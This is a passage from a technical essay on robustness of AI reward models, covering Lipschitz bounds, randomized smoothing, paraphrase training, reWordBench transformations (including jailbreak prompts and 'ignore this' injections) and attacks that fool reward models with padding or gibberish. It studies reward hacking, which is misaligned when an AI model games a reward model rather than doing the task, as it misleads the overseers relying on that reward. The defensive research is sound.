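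The theorem fails for wide filters, because one insertion can change the output by more than the formula allows. Suppose a text alternates between two characters with embeddings +1 and −1, and a filter of width 20 has weights that also alternate between +1 and −1. Inserting one character in the middle of a long text can then change the summed output by 90, while the formula gives a limit of 20 · 2 = 40. For a network with one convolutional layer, multiplying the formula by the filter width q is enough to correct it, since an insertion affects at most q windows. The AG-News model has filters of width 10, for which this example only just reaches the limit. The published guarantees may therefore still hold at that width, but the proof establishes them only for substitutions.

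### Training to a constant of 1

A network trained in the usual way has a Lipschitz constant too large to give a useful guarantee. On SST-2, a set of sentences labelled positive or negative, an ordinary one-layer model reached 87.2% accuracy with a constant of 129 per character. None of its correct answers had a large enough margin to guarantee that a single edit wouldn't change it.

Abad Rocamora and colleagues therefore divide each layer's output by that layer's factor throughout training, which brings the constant of the whole model down to 1 or less. Afterwards they fold the divisions into the weights, so the finished model runs as fast as before. A text with a margin of 2.4 is then safe against any two edits, while one with a margin of 0.9 has no guarantee. Dividing the outputs lowered accuracy on SST-2 to 66.6%, not far above the 55.7% a model gets by always giving the same answer.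 Penalizing the constant in the loss worked no better, because almost no robustness could be proved with a weak penalty, and the classifier almost always gave the same answer with a strong one.

On AG-News, the best version classified 74.80% of unaltered texts correctly. The table gives the share that stayed correct after edits, as estimated by a strong search attack, by checking every neighbour and by the two methods of proof:

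| Characters changed | Search attack | Every neighbour | Interval method | LipsLev |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 62.20% | 62.07% | 29.10% | 38.80% |
| 2 | 46.47% | too slow | not possible | 13.93% |

LipsLev needed about a hundredth of a second per text. At one edit, though, its bound failed to certify more than a third of the safe texts, and at two edits it certified less than a fifth of all texts. The search attack came within 0.13 points of the exhaustive check, so a developer who only wants to find failures at distance one can probably rely on a good search.

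The method does better when the evidence is spread over a long text. On a fake-news dataset, one version had 95.9% accuracy, of which it could guarantee 88.9% against one character edit and 4.3% against ten. Within AG-News, longer texts were also easier to verify. Abad Rocamora and colleagues suggest that a single character is less likely to change the meaning of a longer text.

Applying the bound to a reward is easy in principle, because the margin is already a single number. A reward model has one vector of final weights, w, in place of the difference w₁ − w₂, so for substitutions

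L = ‖w‖ · M(K) · M(E)

and a network with a single convolutional layer needs an extra factor of q to cover insertions and deletions. The certificate also carries over to rankings. If a good response beats a bad one by m points, a total of k edits to the two can't reverse the order as long as kL is less than m.

The harder problem is that these are small convolutional classifiers that read individual characters, while reward models are transformers. Abad Rocamora and colleagues note that nobody has a Lipschitz constant for a tokenizer, that transformers without a tokenizer do poorly on character-level tasks, and that ordinary attention has no global bound. Depth is also a problem, since accuracy fell with each convolutional layer they added, from one to four. *Lipschitz Thinking* (2026), a tutorial on networks with built-in bounds, still calls the method a first step for language, and Luo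 and colleagues describe it only for convolutional classifiers. No one has yet shown that it extends to transformer reward models.

### Averaging over copies with missing words

Randomized smoothing works with any architecture because it puts no limit on the network's weights. CERT-ED makes many copies of a text, deletes each word with probability p, classifies every copy with the model and returns the most common label. Huang and colleagues fine-tune the model on texts with missing words so that it can classify them better.

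Deletion alone gives a guarantee against all kinds of edits. Suppose two texts differ by k substituted words. With probability pᵏ, the procedure deletes all k of those words, and what remains has the same distribution for both texts. The probability that the model picks a given class can therefore differ between the texts by at most 1 − pᵏ. In the worst case, the leading class loses that much and the runner-up gains it. If their probabilities are μ₁ and μ₂, the answer is safe against k edits as long as

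μ₁ − μ₂ > 2(1 − pᵏ)

A mix of insertions, deletions and substitutions does no more damage than the same number of substitutions alone. *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* (2026) restates this result when it uses this certificate.

Even a unanimous vote can't give an unlimited radius. With μ₁ = 1 and μ₂ = 0, pᵏ has to exceed one half, which allows 3 edits at a deletion rate of 80%, 6 at 90% and 13 at 95%. The table compares those ceilings with the results of Huang and colleagues, who used the language model RoBERTa:

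| Texts | Average words | Deletion rate | Accuracy, ordinary → smoothed | Median radius in words | Largest possible |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AG-News | 38 | 80% | 94.8% → 93.3% | 2 | 3 |
| IMDB film reviews | 231 | 90% | 93.5% → 88.3% | 2 | 6 |
| Spam emails | 228 | 90% | 98.0% → 97.8% | 6 | 6 |
| Unreliable news (LUN) | 270 | 90% | 99.2% → 98.3% | 6 | 6 |
| Satirical news | 385 | 95% | 94.2% → 92.1% | 8 | 13 |

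These models lose far less accuracy than the convolutional ones. Each certificate holds with 95% confidence and applies only to the averaged classifier. The models lost the most accuracy on film reviews, where the median radius was only 2. Huang and colleagues attribute this to the importance of single words such as "not". The averaged models also resisted attacks better in practice. On AG-News, the ordinary model's accuracy under five attacks ranged from 22% to 59%, while the averaged model's ranged from 54% to 78%.

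The main drawback is computing time. Huang and colleagues used 1,000 copies of each text to choose the answer and another 4,000 to estimate the radius. Abad Rocamora and colleagues included an earlier version of the method in a comparison, where it took one to two seconds per text with their small networks. It also cut AG-News accuracy from 74.8% to 48.2%, but they seem to have applied it to classifiers trained only on complete texts, which probably explains much of the loss.

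The suitable deletion rate depends on the text's length. *AdaptDel* (Huang, Ohrimenko and colleagues, 2025) raises the rate for longer texts, which increased the average certified radius by more than 50%. Its formula keeps roughly the same number of words in every long text, about 23 if the average text has 231 words and the base rate is 90%.

Adding noise to word vectors cannot replace deleting words. Huang and colleagues calculated that an earlier method that adds such noise certifies no edits for texts longer than two words.

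### From a certified label to a bounded reward

These certificates concern class labels, but the same argument gives a Lipschitz bound for a reward clipped to between 0 and R. The smoothed reward r̄(y) is the average clipped reward over random copies of the response y, with the prompt left complete. If y and y′ are k word edits apart, at most k words of y have no match in y′, and at most k words of y′ have no match in y.

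With probability at least pᵏ, all the unmatched words of a response disappear, and the remaining text is a random selection from the words that the two responses share. This part of the average is the same for both. The rest can differ by at most the full range R, so

|r̄(y) − r̄(y′)| ≤ R · (1 − pᵏ) ≤ R · (1 − p) · k

The smoothed reward therefore satisfies the constraint with L = R(1 − p) per word, for any reward model, including a transformer.

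A tighter limit leaves the model less text to score, because 1 − p is also the chance that it receives any particular word. At p = 0.9, one word can change the reward by at most a tenth of its range, but the model receives only about a tenth of the response. It might still detect a helpful tone or an answer on the wrong topic, but it could hardly check a calculation, and it would miss the "not" in A nine times out of ten. At p = 0.2, most of the text stays readable, but one word can change the reward by up to 80% of its range.

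This bound applies to the exact average, which nobody can compute for a long response. Estimating it from n copies gives a sampling error that can be as large as R/(2√n). For 16 copies that is 12.5% of the range, more than the 10% the bound allows for one edit at p = 0.9. For 1,000 copies it is 1.6%, but a GRPO group of 16 responses would then take 16,000 reward-model calls per prompt. With too few copies, best-of-n would also tend to pick responses whose random deletions happened to raise their estimated scores.

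Another approach, which takes less compute, is to sample edited copies during training and apply the same pairwise penalty used for text vectors. This works with a transformer and adds no compute to scoring, but again it covers only the sampled pairs.

### Smoothness as a response grows

Language models write by appending tokens, and appending a token is an insertion at the end. Nikulkov (2026), in *Reward Models Are Secretly Value Functions*, penalises changes in score along that path. An ordinary reward model produces a number after every token, but training uses only the last one, so the earlier numbers are mostly noise. Nikulkov adds this term to the usual loss for a response whose tokens run from y₀ to y_K:

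Σ (r(x, y₀…y_{k−1}) − SG[r(x, y₀…y_k)])², summed over k from 1 to K

SG stands for "stop-gradient", which means training treats the later score as a fixed target and moves only the earlier one towards it. This trains each intermediate score to predict the next one and so, step by step, the expected final score given the text so far. A second term pulls every intermediate score directly towards the final one.

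With both terms, a reward model based on Llama 3.1 8B was about as accurate on complete responses as without them (92.5% against 92.6%). When it saw only the first half of each response, its accuracy in picking the better one rose from 51.1% to 84.7%. The average squared change per token fell from 9.18 to 0.06, so a typical step shrank from about 3 points to a quarter of a point.

Nikulkov acknowledges that smoothness may conflict with accuracy at tokens that carry important information, and proposes to manage this through the weight of the penalty. These are the results with the smoothness term alone:

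| Weight of the penalty | Accuracy, full response | Accuracy, first half | Mean squared change per token |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 92.6% | 53.4% | 7.98 |
| 0.1 | 92.4% | 61.1% | 0.05 |
| 1 | 91.9% | 75.5% | 0.03 |
| 3 | 91.5% | 82.1% | 0.01 |
| 10 | 87.3% | 76.7% | 0.01 |

Smaller penalty weights achieve most of the smoothing with almost no loss of accuracy, which drops sharply only at the largest weight. The penalty applies to the average change in score, so it still allows an occasional large jump. In one example, the response listed the Fibonacci numbers but gave 10 where 8 belonged, and the score fell steeply at that token. A reward model should react that way, but allowing such jumps means that the penalty doesn't limit the largest possible change, whereas a Lipschitz constraint would.

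The penalty also encourages edit smoothness in only one direction. It compares a text only with its own beginning, never A with C or a correct spelling with a typo. Because of the stop-gradient, the score of the finished response appears only as a target, so the penalty doesn't directly constrain the score that the policy is trying to raise. Nikulkov notes that the score often jumps at the final token, which marks the end of the response. Suppose a policy adds n tokens of padding, each changing the running score by at most δ, and the end marker can change it by at most J. The scores of the finished responses with and without padding can then differ by as much as nδ + 2J, so the jumps matter even when the running score changes smoothly between them.

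The reinforcement-learning results don't show that the penalty reduces reward hacking. In comparisons scored by a judge model, the policy trained with the new reward model won 33.7% of the time and the one trained with the ordinary reward model won 34.3%. The benefit was a 27% cut in peak memory during PPO training, because the new reward model's network could also predict future reward.

*TDRM* (Zhang, Cai and colleagues, 2025) applies a similar idea to whole steps of mathematical reasoning. Its training lowered the average local Lipschitz constant between consecutive steps from 0.3331 to 0.2741, and best-of-n results improved by up to 6.6%. The method also changes each step's reward according to the step's length, so smoothness may not account for all the gain.

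### Which changes edit distance handles well

Edit distance works well for small changes to the text that don't affect quality, such as typos, stray punctuation, spacing and short padding. With L = 0.1 per word, a misspelling or an added "Okay" can shift a judge's implied preference from 50% to no more than 52.5%. The constraint protects less against longer padding, since a 30-word disclaimer could raise the reward by 3 points.

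An edit constraint works badly where a single word decides whether the answer is right, as "not" does in A. Huang and colleagues admit that a few edits can change the meaning in some tasks. They contrast sentiment, which may depend on one adjective, with fake news, where the evidence is usually spread through the text. The constraint is therefore easier to justify for the overall quality of an essay than for medical instructions, code or short factual answers.

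The ERP distance partly solves this, because it can weight words differently. If the developer gives "not" a vector ten times as long as the others, deleting it can change the reward ten times as much as deleting an ordinary word. But the developer would have to do the same for "never", "unsafe", every digit in a dose and any other word that might matter. Each of these words would also give the policy an easy way to change the reward, because inserting a needless "not" could change it as much as deleting a necessary one.

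Paraphrases such as A and B can be many edits apart whichever unit is used, so the limit has little effect on longer responses. With p = 0.9, the smoothed reward can differ by more than 99% of its range between two responses that are at least 44 words apart, and a full rewrite of a 200-word answer changes far more words than that. A policy can therefore still get almost any extra reward that the reward model assigns to a particular phrasing of the same advice.

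## Constraining the reward by semantic equivalence

The semantic distance between A and B, the two correct warnings about ibuprofen and warfarin, is zero, although they are seven word edits apart. To use semantic distance, the developer needs a way to decide which texts mean the same thing, and no method does this without errors.

### What a distance of zero requires

Two texts at distance zero must get equal scores, whatever L is. Semantic equivalence sorts the responses into classes, each holding all the ways of saying one thing, and the reward can depend only on the class:

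r(x, y) = R(x, [y])

where [y] is the class that contains y. Mathematicians call this an invariance.

The classes exist only if equivalence is transitive, which *Where Is Uncertainty Observed?* (2026) assumes in its account of methods that group a model's answers by meaning. If y means the same as y′, and y′ the same as y″, then y has to mean the same as y″. The triangle inequality also requires this, since equivalent texts are at distance 0 and 0 + 0 = 0. But people's judgements of equivalence aren't always transitive. Someone might accept "should not be combined" as a paraphrase of "must not be combined", then "are best not combined" as a paraphrase of that, and a few steps later reach "can be combined with care". The constraint would require every text in that chain to get the same score.

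Invariance also doesn't put the classes in the right order. The earlier reward that was smooth under edit distance but preferred a wrong answer scored A at 0, B at 0.7, C at 0 and D at 0.5. The closest invariant reward, in the least-squares sense, gives each class its average score, so the two correct warnings, A and B, both get 0.35. C recommends taking the two drugs together and D only permits it, so they differ slightly in meaning and keep their own scores. D now beats both correct warnings, though its lead over A shrinks from 0.5 to 0.15. Merging C and D because they are equally dangerous would give both 0.25 and correct the ranking, but that merge would be based on equal utility, not equal meaning.

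To limit how much the reward differs between classes, the developer needs a graded semantic distance. Setting the distance between any two different classes to 1 is too crude, because leaving out a minor detail then counts as much as reversing the advice. One could split each response into claims, give each claim a weight, and define the distance between two responses as the total weight of the claims that only one of them makes. This distance is zero for paraphrases and obeys the triangle inequality. But someone has to decide that the claim about warfarin weighs more than a remark about taking tablets with food, and a model has to extract the claims correctly.

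### Four stand-ins for equivalence

The most common stand-in for semantic equivalence is a generated paraphrase. A language model rewrites a response, and the developer assumes the two texts are equivalent. Wu and colleagues asked Llama-3-70B-instruct to keep both the style and the exact meaning, and checked only a small sample by hand. The typical error is a small shift in meaning, as when one of their paraphrases dropped the word "common" from "Common ocean animals include sharks, whales, and dolphins." Such shifts accumulate in long responses. If a paraphraser preserves each claim 98% of the time and its errors are independent, it preserves all the claims in a 20-claim response only 67% of the time.

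A paraphraser also tends to write in its own style, so its rewrites may cover only a few of the ways to say something. *Hallucination-R1* (2026) addresses both problems in training a model to rephrase questions. A second language model checks whether each rewrite keeps the meaning, and rewrites that fail get no reward. Those that pass get a higher reward if they differ from the other rewrites of the same question.

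Back-translation translates a text into another language and back. Wu and colleagues went from English to Spanish and back five times, which lets mistakes build up. The sentence about ocean animals came back as "Common incidences of sharks, whales and dolphins from the ocean." The prompt "Name two animal species that live in the ocean" became a statement beginning "It names", probably because the Spanish verb "nombra" can be either a command or a description. The typical error is therefore garbled language, and it is reasonable for a reward model to give a garbled response a lower score.

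Paraphrasing and back-translation generate new texts. A developer who already has two responses can test them for mutual entailment, meaning that each must be true whenever the other is. *BEACON* (2026), a system for detecting false statements by language models, uses a classifier trained on entailment judgements and puts two responses in the same cluster if the classifier gives entailment a probability of at least 0.5 in each direction. BEACON also uses embedding distances, which measure how much responses differ, which a yes-or-no test cannot.

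The classifier sometimes merges answers that differ in meaning. *Anchor and Check* (2026) audited 200 merged pairs of short answers to factual questions and found that 8% were clearly wrong. Because equivalence is transitive, these errors accumulate as classes grow. Building a class of ten texts takes nine merges, and at that error rate, with independent errors, about 53% of such classes would contain at least one wrong merge. A large language model used as the judge seems more likely to separate equivalent answers than to merge different ones. *Rethinking Uncertainty Evaluation in Large Language Models* (2026) cites audits with about 94% accuracy on short factual answers, in which the model's errors were mostly splitting up wordy refusals that belonged together.

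Longer responses probably produce many more false splits. If one of two good explanations includes an extra example, it entails the other but the other does not entail it, so the test puts them in different classes. Even A and B might fail a strict test, because "should not" is weaker than "must not", although the patient would do the same thing after reading either.

A similarity threshold counts two texts as equivalent if the cosine between their embeddings is high enough. This tends to accept negations and reject rewrites that share few words, for the reasons we saw with text encoders. A threshold also can't define equivalence classes, because two texts that are each equivalent to a third may not be equivalent to each other. With a cutoff of 0.7, the cosine between those two could be as low as −0.02, which makes them practically unrelated. Grouping texts through such shared matches could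 soon put nearly all of them in one class.

Entailment may not group texts better than embeddings do. *Estimating Semantic Alphabet Size for LLM Uncertainty Quantification* (2025) compared three methods with groupings made by people: entailment judged by a language model, entailment judged by a small classifier, and clustering by embeddings. The methods scored between 0.60 and 0.89 on several measures of agreement, and none was best on all of them.

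A false split can leave the reward model too sensitive to wording, while a false merge can force it to give similar rewards to texts that differ in meaning. When the stakes are as high as they are with warfarin, a developer should probably accept more false splits to avoid false merges.

### What reWordBench changes

Wu and colleagues built reWordBench from the examples in RewardBench, each of which has a prompt, a better response and a worse one. They changed these inputs in 28 ways:

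| Group | Transformations |
|---|---|
| Controlled (9) | ten quotation marks on each side; spaces around punctuation; an added Twitter handle; an added Twitter link; empty phrases such as "and true is true"; the better response quoted before the prompt, or after it, with an instruction to ignore it; the prompt encoded by shifting every letter 13 places, or 2 |
| Naturalistic (10) | paraphrase; back-translation; conversion to speech and back; look-alike characters; swapped neighbouring letters; random wrong letters; wrong letters from neighbouring keys; inserted letters; deleted letters; one deleted word |
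| Targeted (9) | Python code shortened by a program; comments calling the better code bad and the worse code good; comments calling both bad; each response's code followed by the other's; swapped answer formats in mathematics; four jailbreak prompts, which try to make a model give harmful answers |

Many of these changes preserve meaning but lower quality. Putting ten quotation marks around an answer makes it uglier, and a reward model could fairly lower its reward for that. Wu and colleagues therefore evaluate rankings instead of raw rewards. When a change alters the responses, they apply it to both, so any loss of style affects both and the better one should still rank higher. They measure how much the share of correctly ranked pairs drops.

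A reward model can pass a ranking test and still be oversensitive. When Wu and colleagues added the empty phrases, the accuracy of one reward model, QRM-Llama3.1-8B, rose from 70.6% to 83.5%, even though the model was clearly responding to meaningless text. They also found transformations that barely affected accuracy but drastically changed the raw rewards, so they regard the accuracy drops as a lower bound on the problem.

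Wu and colleagues tested seven reward models that output a number, three that write a verdict, and GPT-4o. All of them lost accuracy on at least some transformations. Replacing characters with look-alikes that a person can't tell from the originals reduced one model's accuracy from 89.8% to 50.8%. Another model ranked 96.3% of the Python pairs correctly, but only 10.4% after they added the misleading comments. Among the seven models that output a number, the most accurate one on the original inputs was no longer the most accurate under 18 of the 28 transformations.

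The most useful comparison for choosing a distance is between deleting a word and paraphrasing. Deleting one random word from the prompt and one from each response changed accuracy by at most 4.4 points in any model, while paraphrasing lowered it by about 7 to 16 points. These reward models therefore already seem fairly stable under single-word edits, at least in their rankings, but much less stable under paraphrasing, which should leave the semantic distance at zero. However, some of the drop from paraphrasing may come from imperfect paraphrases, and a randomly chosen word is seldom the one that matters.

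The benchmark also uses embedding similarity as a stand-in for semantic equivalence. For back-translation, conversion to speech and word deletion, Wu and colleagues kept a transformed text only if its embedding had a cosine of at least 0.7 with the original's. Deleting "not" from A would produce C, which would very probably pass this filter, since text encoders often give a sentence and its negation a cosine above 0.9. A reward model would then be scored as correct only if it gave the dangerous answer A's rank. The filter also discards rewrites whose embeddings differ too much from the original's, so the benchmark probably understates the effect of thorough rewording.

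### Training paraphrases to score alike

To make a reward model more robust, Wu and colleagues paraphrased every response y in a training set to get ỹ and minimised

(RM(x, y) − s)² + α(RM(x, y) − RM(x, ỹ))²

where RM is the reward model and s is the score that people gave the original. The first term is ordinary regression. It also keeps the model from satisfying the second term by giving every response the same score. The second term pulls the scores of a response and its paraphrase together, and α sets how hard. This is a penalty on sampled pairs, so it approximates the invariance without guaranteeing it.

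They compared it with plain data augmentation, which treats the paraphrase as one more training example with the same label:

(RM(x, y) − s)² + (RM(x, ỹ) − s)²

The reward models started from a Llama 3 model that had already learned to follow instructions, and the training data, HelpSteer2, consisted of open-ended conversations. Wu and colleagues mostly used α = 10. In the table, the arrows run from the standard reward model to the regularised one, and the drops are in percentage points:

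| Category | Accuracy, original inputs | Accuracy, transformed inputs | Drop, standard | Drop, augmentation | Drop, regularised |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 93.6% → 90.5% | 78.3% → 82.6% | 15.3 | 12.2 | 7.9 |
| Chat Hard | 70.6% → 66.4% | 54.1% → 57.7% | 16.6 | 12.9 | 8.7 |
| Safety | 84.6% → 78.9% | 75.3% → 73.1% | 9.2 | 7.2 | 5.8 |
| Reasoning | 86.6% → 84.9% | 65.9% → 69.1% | 20.7 | 18.2 | 15.8 |

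The regularised model had the smallest drop in every category, but it started from a lower accuracy on the original inputs. In Chat, the drop shrank by 7.4 points, of which 3.1 came from the lower start and 4.3 from better accuracy on transformed inputs. In Safety, the drop shrank only because of the lower start, and accuracy on transformed inputs fell by 2.2 points. Wu and colleagues suggest that this is because the training data had no explicit safety examples, but it had no explicit code or arithmetic either, and Reasoning still improved.

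The model gained less on paraphrases, which it had trained on, than on most of the changes it had never trained on. Its drop under paraphrasing shrank from 5.0 to 1.4 points in Chat and from 11.8 to 3.9 in Safety, where augmentation did better, at 2.4. But the drop barely changed in Chat Hard, from 6.6 to 6.4, and grew in Reasoning, from 4.9 to 5.5. The Reasoning figure is hard to interpret because that category consists of code and mathematics, which the benchmark's own list excludes from paraphrasing. In Chat Hard, where the responses differ subtly, some paraphrases may have removed the difference that made one response better. The same language model wrote the paraphrases for training and for the test, so even the good results don't show how the reward model would score another writer's paraphrases.

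A wrong paraphrase does a lot of damage at α = 10. Suppose people score A at 1 and C at 0, both are in the training data, and the paraphraser mistakenly turns A into C. If the model can set the two scores a and c freely, it minimises

(a − 1)² + c² + α(a − c)²

which gives a gap a − c of 1/(1 + 2α). With α = 10, that is 1/21, so less than 5% of the true difference between the safe answer and the dangerous one survives. A larger network may learn that this paraphrase is an exception, but that becomes less likely if the paraphraser makes the same mistake often.

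### Whether the robust reward model picks better responses

Wu and colleagues then used the reward models to improve a policy, either by best-of-n with 64 responses per prompt or by fine-tuning the policy on the chosen responses. In comparisons judged by other language models, the regularised reward model's choices beat the standard model's up to 59% of the time.

Language models used as judges tend to favour longer answers, so Wu and colleagues repeated the comparison on pairs whose lengths differed by at most three tokens. With Llama-3-70B-Instruct as the judge, the regularised model won 58%, 57% and 52% of the time in three settings. With Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, it won 50%, 54% and 47%. Each figure comes from 100 to 250 pairs, so the sampling error is about 3 to 5 points, and the second judge's results are consistent with no improvement. Llama-3-70B also wrote the training paraphrases, so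 the regularised reward model may have learned some of Llama's wording preferences, which would help with that judge and not with the other.

Neither setting involved reinforcement learning over many steps, so the results are mild evidence of better selection but give little indication of how long the regularised model would remain reliable during such training.

### Why the training helped with other changes

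A simple model makes the benefit less surprising. Suppose the reward is a weighted sum of uncorrelated features of the text, such as the share of rare words or the number of commas. Take a feature with variance v across the training responses, and suppose paraphrasing shifts it by a random amount with mean zero and variance σ². For this feature the second term of the loss adds ασ² times the squared weight, and the best weight shrinks by the factor

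v / (v + ασ²)

With α = 10, a feature loses half its weight if paraphrasing typically shifts it by about a third of its standard deviation. A paraphrase changes vocabulary, word order and punctuation together, so the reward model relies less on all of them. Any later transformation that works through those features has less effect, even if it looks nothing like a paraphrase. Useful features also lose weight, which would explain some of the lost accuracy on the original inputs.

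In this model, data augmentation is equivalent to regularisation with α = 1/2. Augmentation may therefore give smaller gains because it regularises more weakly. Comparing the two at equal strength would show whether the form of the loss matters.

The transformation that quotes the better response before the prompt is a good test case, because it leaves the responses themselves unchanged. Wu and colleagues measured it at several strengths:

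| α | Accuracy, original inputs | Accuracy, transformed inputs |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 85.5% | 28.2% |
| 1 | 82.4% | 37.0% |
| 3 | 80.8% | 59.5% |
| 5 | 83.3% | 57.1% |
| 10 | 82.6% | 65.8% |
| 20 | 80.2% | 72.0% |

Without regularisation, accuracy fell far below the 50% expected from random guessing. The prompt told the model to ignore a certain text, and the reward model apparently marked down the response that repeated it. Paraphrasing a response while keeping its prompt changes how many words the two share, so the penalty trains the model not to let shared wording affect the score. I think this is the most likely reason for the improvement, but Wu and colleagues didn't test it, and general regularisation could also be responsible. In imitation learning, as we saw, dropout and weight decay often did as well as an explicit smoothness constraint, so it would be useful to try them here at a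 strength that reduces accuracy by the same amount.

The formula also predicts that the training won't help with features that paraphrasing doesn't change, because for them σ² = 0 and the weight doesn't shrink. Wu and colleagues told their paraphraser to maintain the style, so confident tone, bullet points and flattery probably survived in most rewrites, and length probably didn't change much. These are among the features that policies exploit most. If they are irrelevant in the domain, a developer who wants the reward not to depend on them needs rewrites that deliberately vary them.

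### When the instruction changes and the response doesn't

A user can also phrase the same request in several ways. The constraint used so far keeps the prompt fixed, so handling rephrased prompts requires a second constraint, |r(x, y) − r(x′, y)| ≤ L · d(x, x′), where the distance between equivalent prompts is zero. Wu and colleagues tried paraphrasing prompts during training, but in preliminary experiments this worked less well than paraphrasing responses.

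The clearest test comes from robotics, where a vision-language model can score a robot's progress on an instruction and developers use such scores as rewards. *Same Trajectory, Contradictory Rewards (ROBORMBENCH)* (Jeung, Yoon and colleagues, 2026) pairs 2,390 recordings of real robots, each labelled with the robot's true progress, with 21,673 verified paraphrases of the instructions, about nine per recording. Some paraphrases replace words, some change the sentence structure, and others reword the action or the goal. The recording stays the same across its paraphrases, so any change in the score comes from the wording.

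Rewording could substantially change the predicted progress, and sometimes changed the same behaviour from a failure to a success or the reverse. The problem was widespread among both proprietary and open-source models, and neither larger models nor explicit reasoning reliably reduced it. It also grew as the paraphrases moved further from the original wording. All of these paraphrases are at semantic distance zero from the original, so the scores were following something closer to edit distance. Reward models trained specifically on robot recordings were much more stable.

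Some of this instability may come from poor video understanding. *GridWM-Judge*, a benchmark of vision-language judges in simple grid worlds, also finds that harmless rewording changes verdicts of success or failure, and suggests that the judges can't reliably track what each action did. If a judge can't determine whether the robot succeeded, small cues in the wording may determine its verdict. Paraphrase training could make such a judge consistent without making it accurate. The problem may also be less severe for text, since *RoboReward* (2026) reports that vision-language models are far worse at rewarding robot tasks than at judging images or text.

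The harm from prompt sensitivity depends on how developers use the score. A rewording that raises every candidate's score equally has no effect in GRPO or best-of-n. But a robot's reward often depends on whether the score passes a fixed threshold for success, so an equal shift can change the reward. A policy usually can't choose its prompt, so prompt sensitivity adds noise to training more than it gives the policy something to exploit.

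Training on paraphrases may not be enough to remove sensitivity to wording. *Rephrase Before You Act* (Cui, 2026) tested robot-control policies, not reward models. One policy turned on a stove every time when told to "switch on the stove" but only 2% of the time when told to "switch on the hot plate". Another had already been fine-tuned on rephrased instructions, but a single edit to an instruction still changed its success rate by up to 61 points.

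### Rewriting a text before scoring it

Cui left the robot's policy unchanged and rewrote its instructions. A language model generated ten to twenty rules from evidence of which phrasings had worked on a few training tasks. It then rewrote each new instruction once using those rules, which raised success on twelve unseen tasks by a relative 16 to 27%.

A reward model could use the same idea to get closer to an exact invariance. Suppose a paraphraser turns the response y into various rewrites, and we define r̄(y) as the average reward of those rewrites. If the rewards lie between 0 and R, then

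|r̄(y) − r̄(y′)| ≤ R · TV(y, y′)

where TV is the total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that the paraphraser assigns to any set of rewrites when it starts from y and from y′. If the paraphraser writes the same things whether it starts from A or from B, TV is zero and so is the gap in reward. No one has to retrain the reward model, and the bound holds for any architecture, as it did when we averaged over copies with missing words.

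In practice a rewrite keeps traces of the original wording, so TV won't be zero, and for long responses it could be close to 1. Generating four rewrites for each of 16 responses also adds 64 texts to every GRPO group. The paraphraser might correct a mistake in the response, and the policy would then be rewarded for an answer it didn't write. The policy could even learn to include phrases that make the paraphraser produce something better. I don't know of any test of this method on reward models for text.

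### What paraphrases leave uncovered

Training on paraphrases teaches a reward model about meaningful, fluent text but not about nonsense, which has no paraphrase. *Fooling Reward Models with Gibberish* (2026) studies attacks that use nonsense, and notes that most known reward hacking has exploited superficial features of meaningful text. It also cites a study in which empty characters or malformed tokens exposed weaknesses in models that check answers during reinforcement learning. A policy starts out writing fluent text, so it may rarely produce such strings, but training can lead it to produce them, as it did in the hedging experiment. The developer can add nonsense to the training data with a low score, which addresses the problem through labels rather than through invariance.

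Near-paraphrases that change the answer are a more common danger. A and C belong to different classes, so the invariance allows any reward gap between them, including one in the wrong direction. The penalty may also make the correct gap harder to learn. Paraphrases express a prohibition as "should not", "must not" or "avoid", so the penalty discourages the reward model from relying on the word "not", and the model has to learn a more general representation of negation. If it doesn't, it will confuse A and C more than before. Chen and colleagues' synonym training had a similar side effect on antonyms. Wu and colleagues' benchmark wouldn't reveal this problem, because its transformations are supposed to leave the ranking unchanged.

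The developer therefore needs examples from the notice list as well. *HARVE* (2026) provides 1,203 pairs, each with a good answer and a matching bad one designed to fool a reward model. Some of the bad answers cite fake authorities, flatter the user or answer a slightly different question. Others omit a necessary reasoning step or reverse a key burden, such as which party in a legal dispute has the burden of proof. That last change can be as small as deleting the "not" from A.

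HARVE uses pairs of this kind to edit a finished reward model. It finds training pairs in which the model prefers the bad answer, estimates the directions in the model's internal vectors that go with the mistake, and removes those directions from the final layer's weights w:

w′ = w − Pw

where P projects onto the space that the directions span. The reward then no longer changes when a response moves along any of them. This can stop the model from preferring the bad answer, but if the good and bad answers differ only along the removed directions, they end up with exactly the same score.

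## Combining distances and setting the bound

Each of the three distances handles some pairs of texts badly, so before training, a developer should check whether any bound L can work with their chosen distance. A few dozen pairs from the ignore and notice lists are enough for a first answer. The same calculation shows whether adding another constraint would help.

### A feasibility test

For each pair on the notice list, the developer chooses a required gap g, the least by which the better response should outscore the worse one. For each pair on the ignore list, they choose a tolerance t, the largest gap they can accept. The constraint permits a gap of L · d, so L has to meet these conditions:

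- L ≥ g/d for every pair that must differ
- L ≤ t/d for every pair that must agree

Suppose the two correct warnings, A and B, must score within 0.1 of each other, and each must score at least 1 higher than the dangerous answers, C and D, so that judges would prefer the warning at least 73% of the time. The table shows the results of the test for word edits and for two sets of invented whole-text embedding distances. The first set imitates an encoder that puts a reworded text further from the original than a negated one, as most encoders in Cao's test did. The second imitates a very good encoder.

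| Distance | A to B | Closest safe and dangerous answers | L must be at least | L must be at most |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| word edits | 7 | 1 (A and C) | 1 | 0.014 |
| ordinary encoder (invented) | 0.50 | 0.25 (A and C) | 4 | 0.2 |
| very good encoder (invented) | 0.10 | 0.80 (all four pairs) | 1.25 | 1 |

No value of L works in any row. Edit distance misses by a factor of 70, the ordinary encoder by 20, and the very good encoder by 1.25. If the tolerance were raised to 0.125, the very good encoder would work with L = 1.25.

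Rescaling the distances or the scores changes L but not whether a usable L exists. With one gap g and one tolerance t for all pairs, a usable L exists only if the largest distance on the ignore list, divided by the smallest on the notice list, is at most t/g. Here, every ignore pair must be at least ten times closer than every notice pair, which is hard for any encoder to achieve.

A standard value of L can't replace the test. Luo and colleagues describe a constant of at most 1 per character edit for LipsLev. That suits a classifier, whose label depends only on which class scores highest. For a reward on the Bradley–Terry scale, the same constant lets the reward change by at most one point when "not" becomes "now", which is just enough if the required gap is 1 but too little if it is 3.

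The tolerance should also reflect how strongly training optimises the policy. With a KL penalty coefficient of τ = 0.1, an unearned reward gap of 0.1 multiplies the odds of the favoured response by about 2.7. Keeping that change under 10% requires a tolerance of about 0.01, which divides every upper limit in the table by ten.

Setting L too low is the more serious mistake, because no reward model can then meet the required gaps, however good its data. If L is too high, a reward model can still learn to score A and B alike, but the constraint doesn't force it to. So when no L passes, a developer will usually do best to set L at the lower limit and deal with the ignore list by other means.

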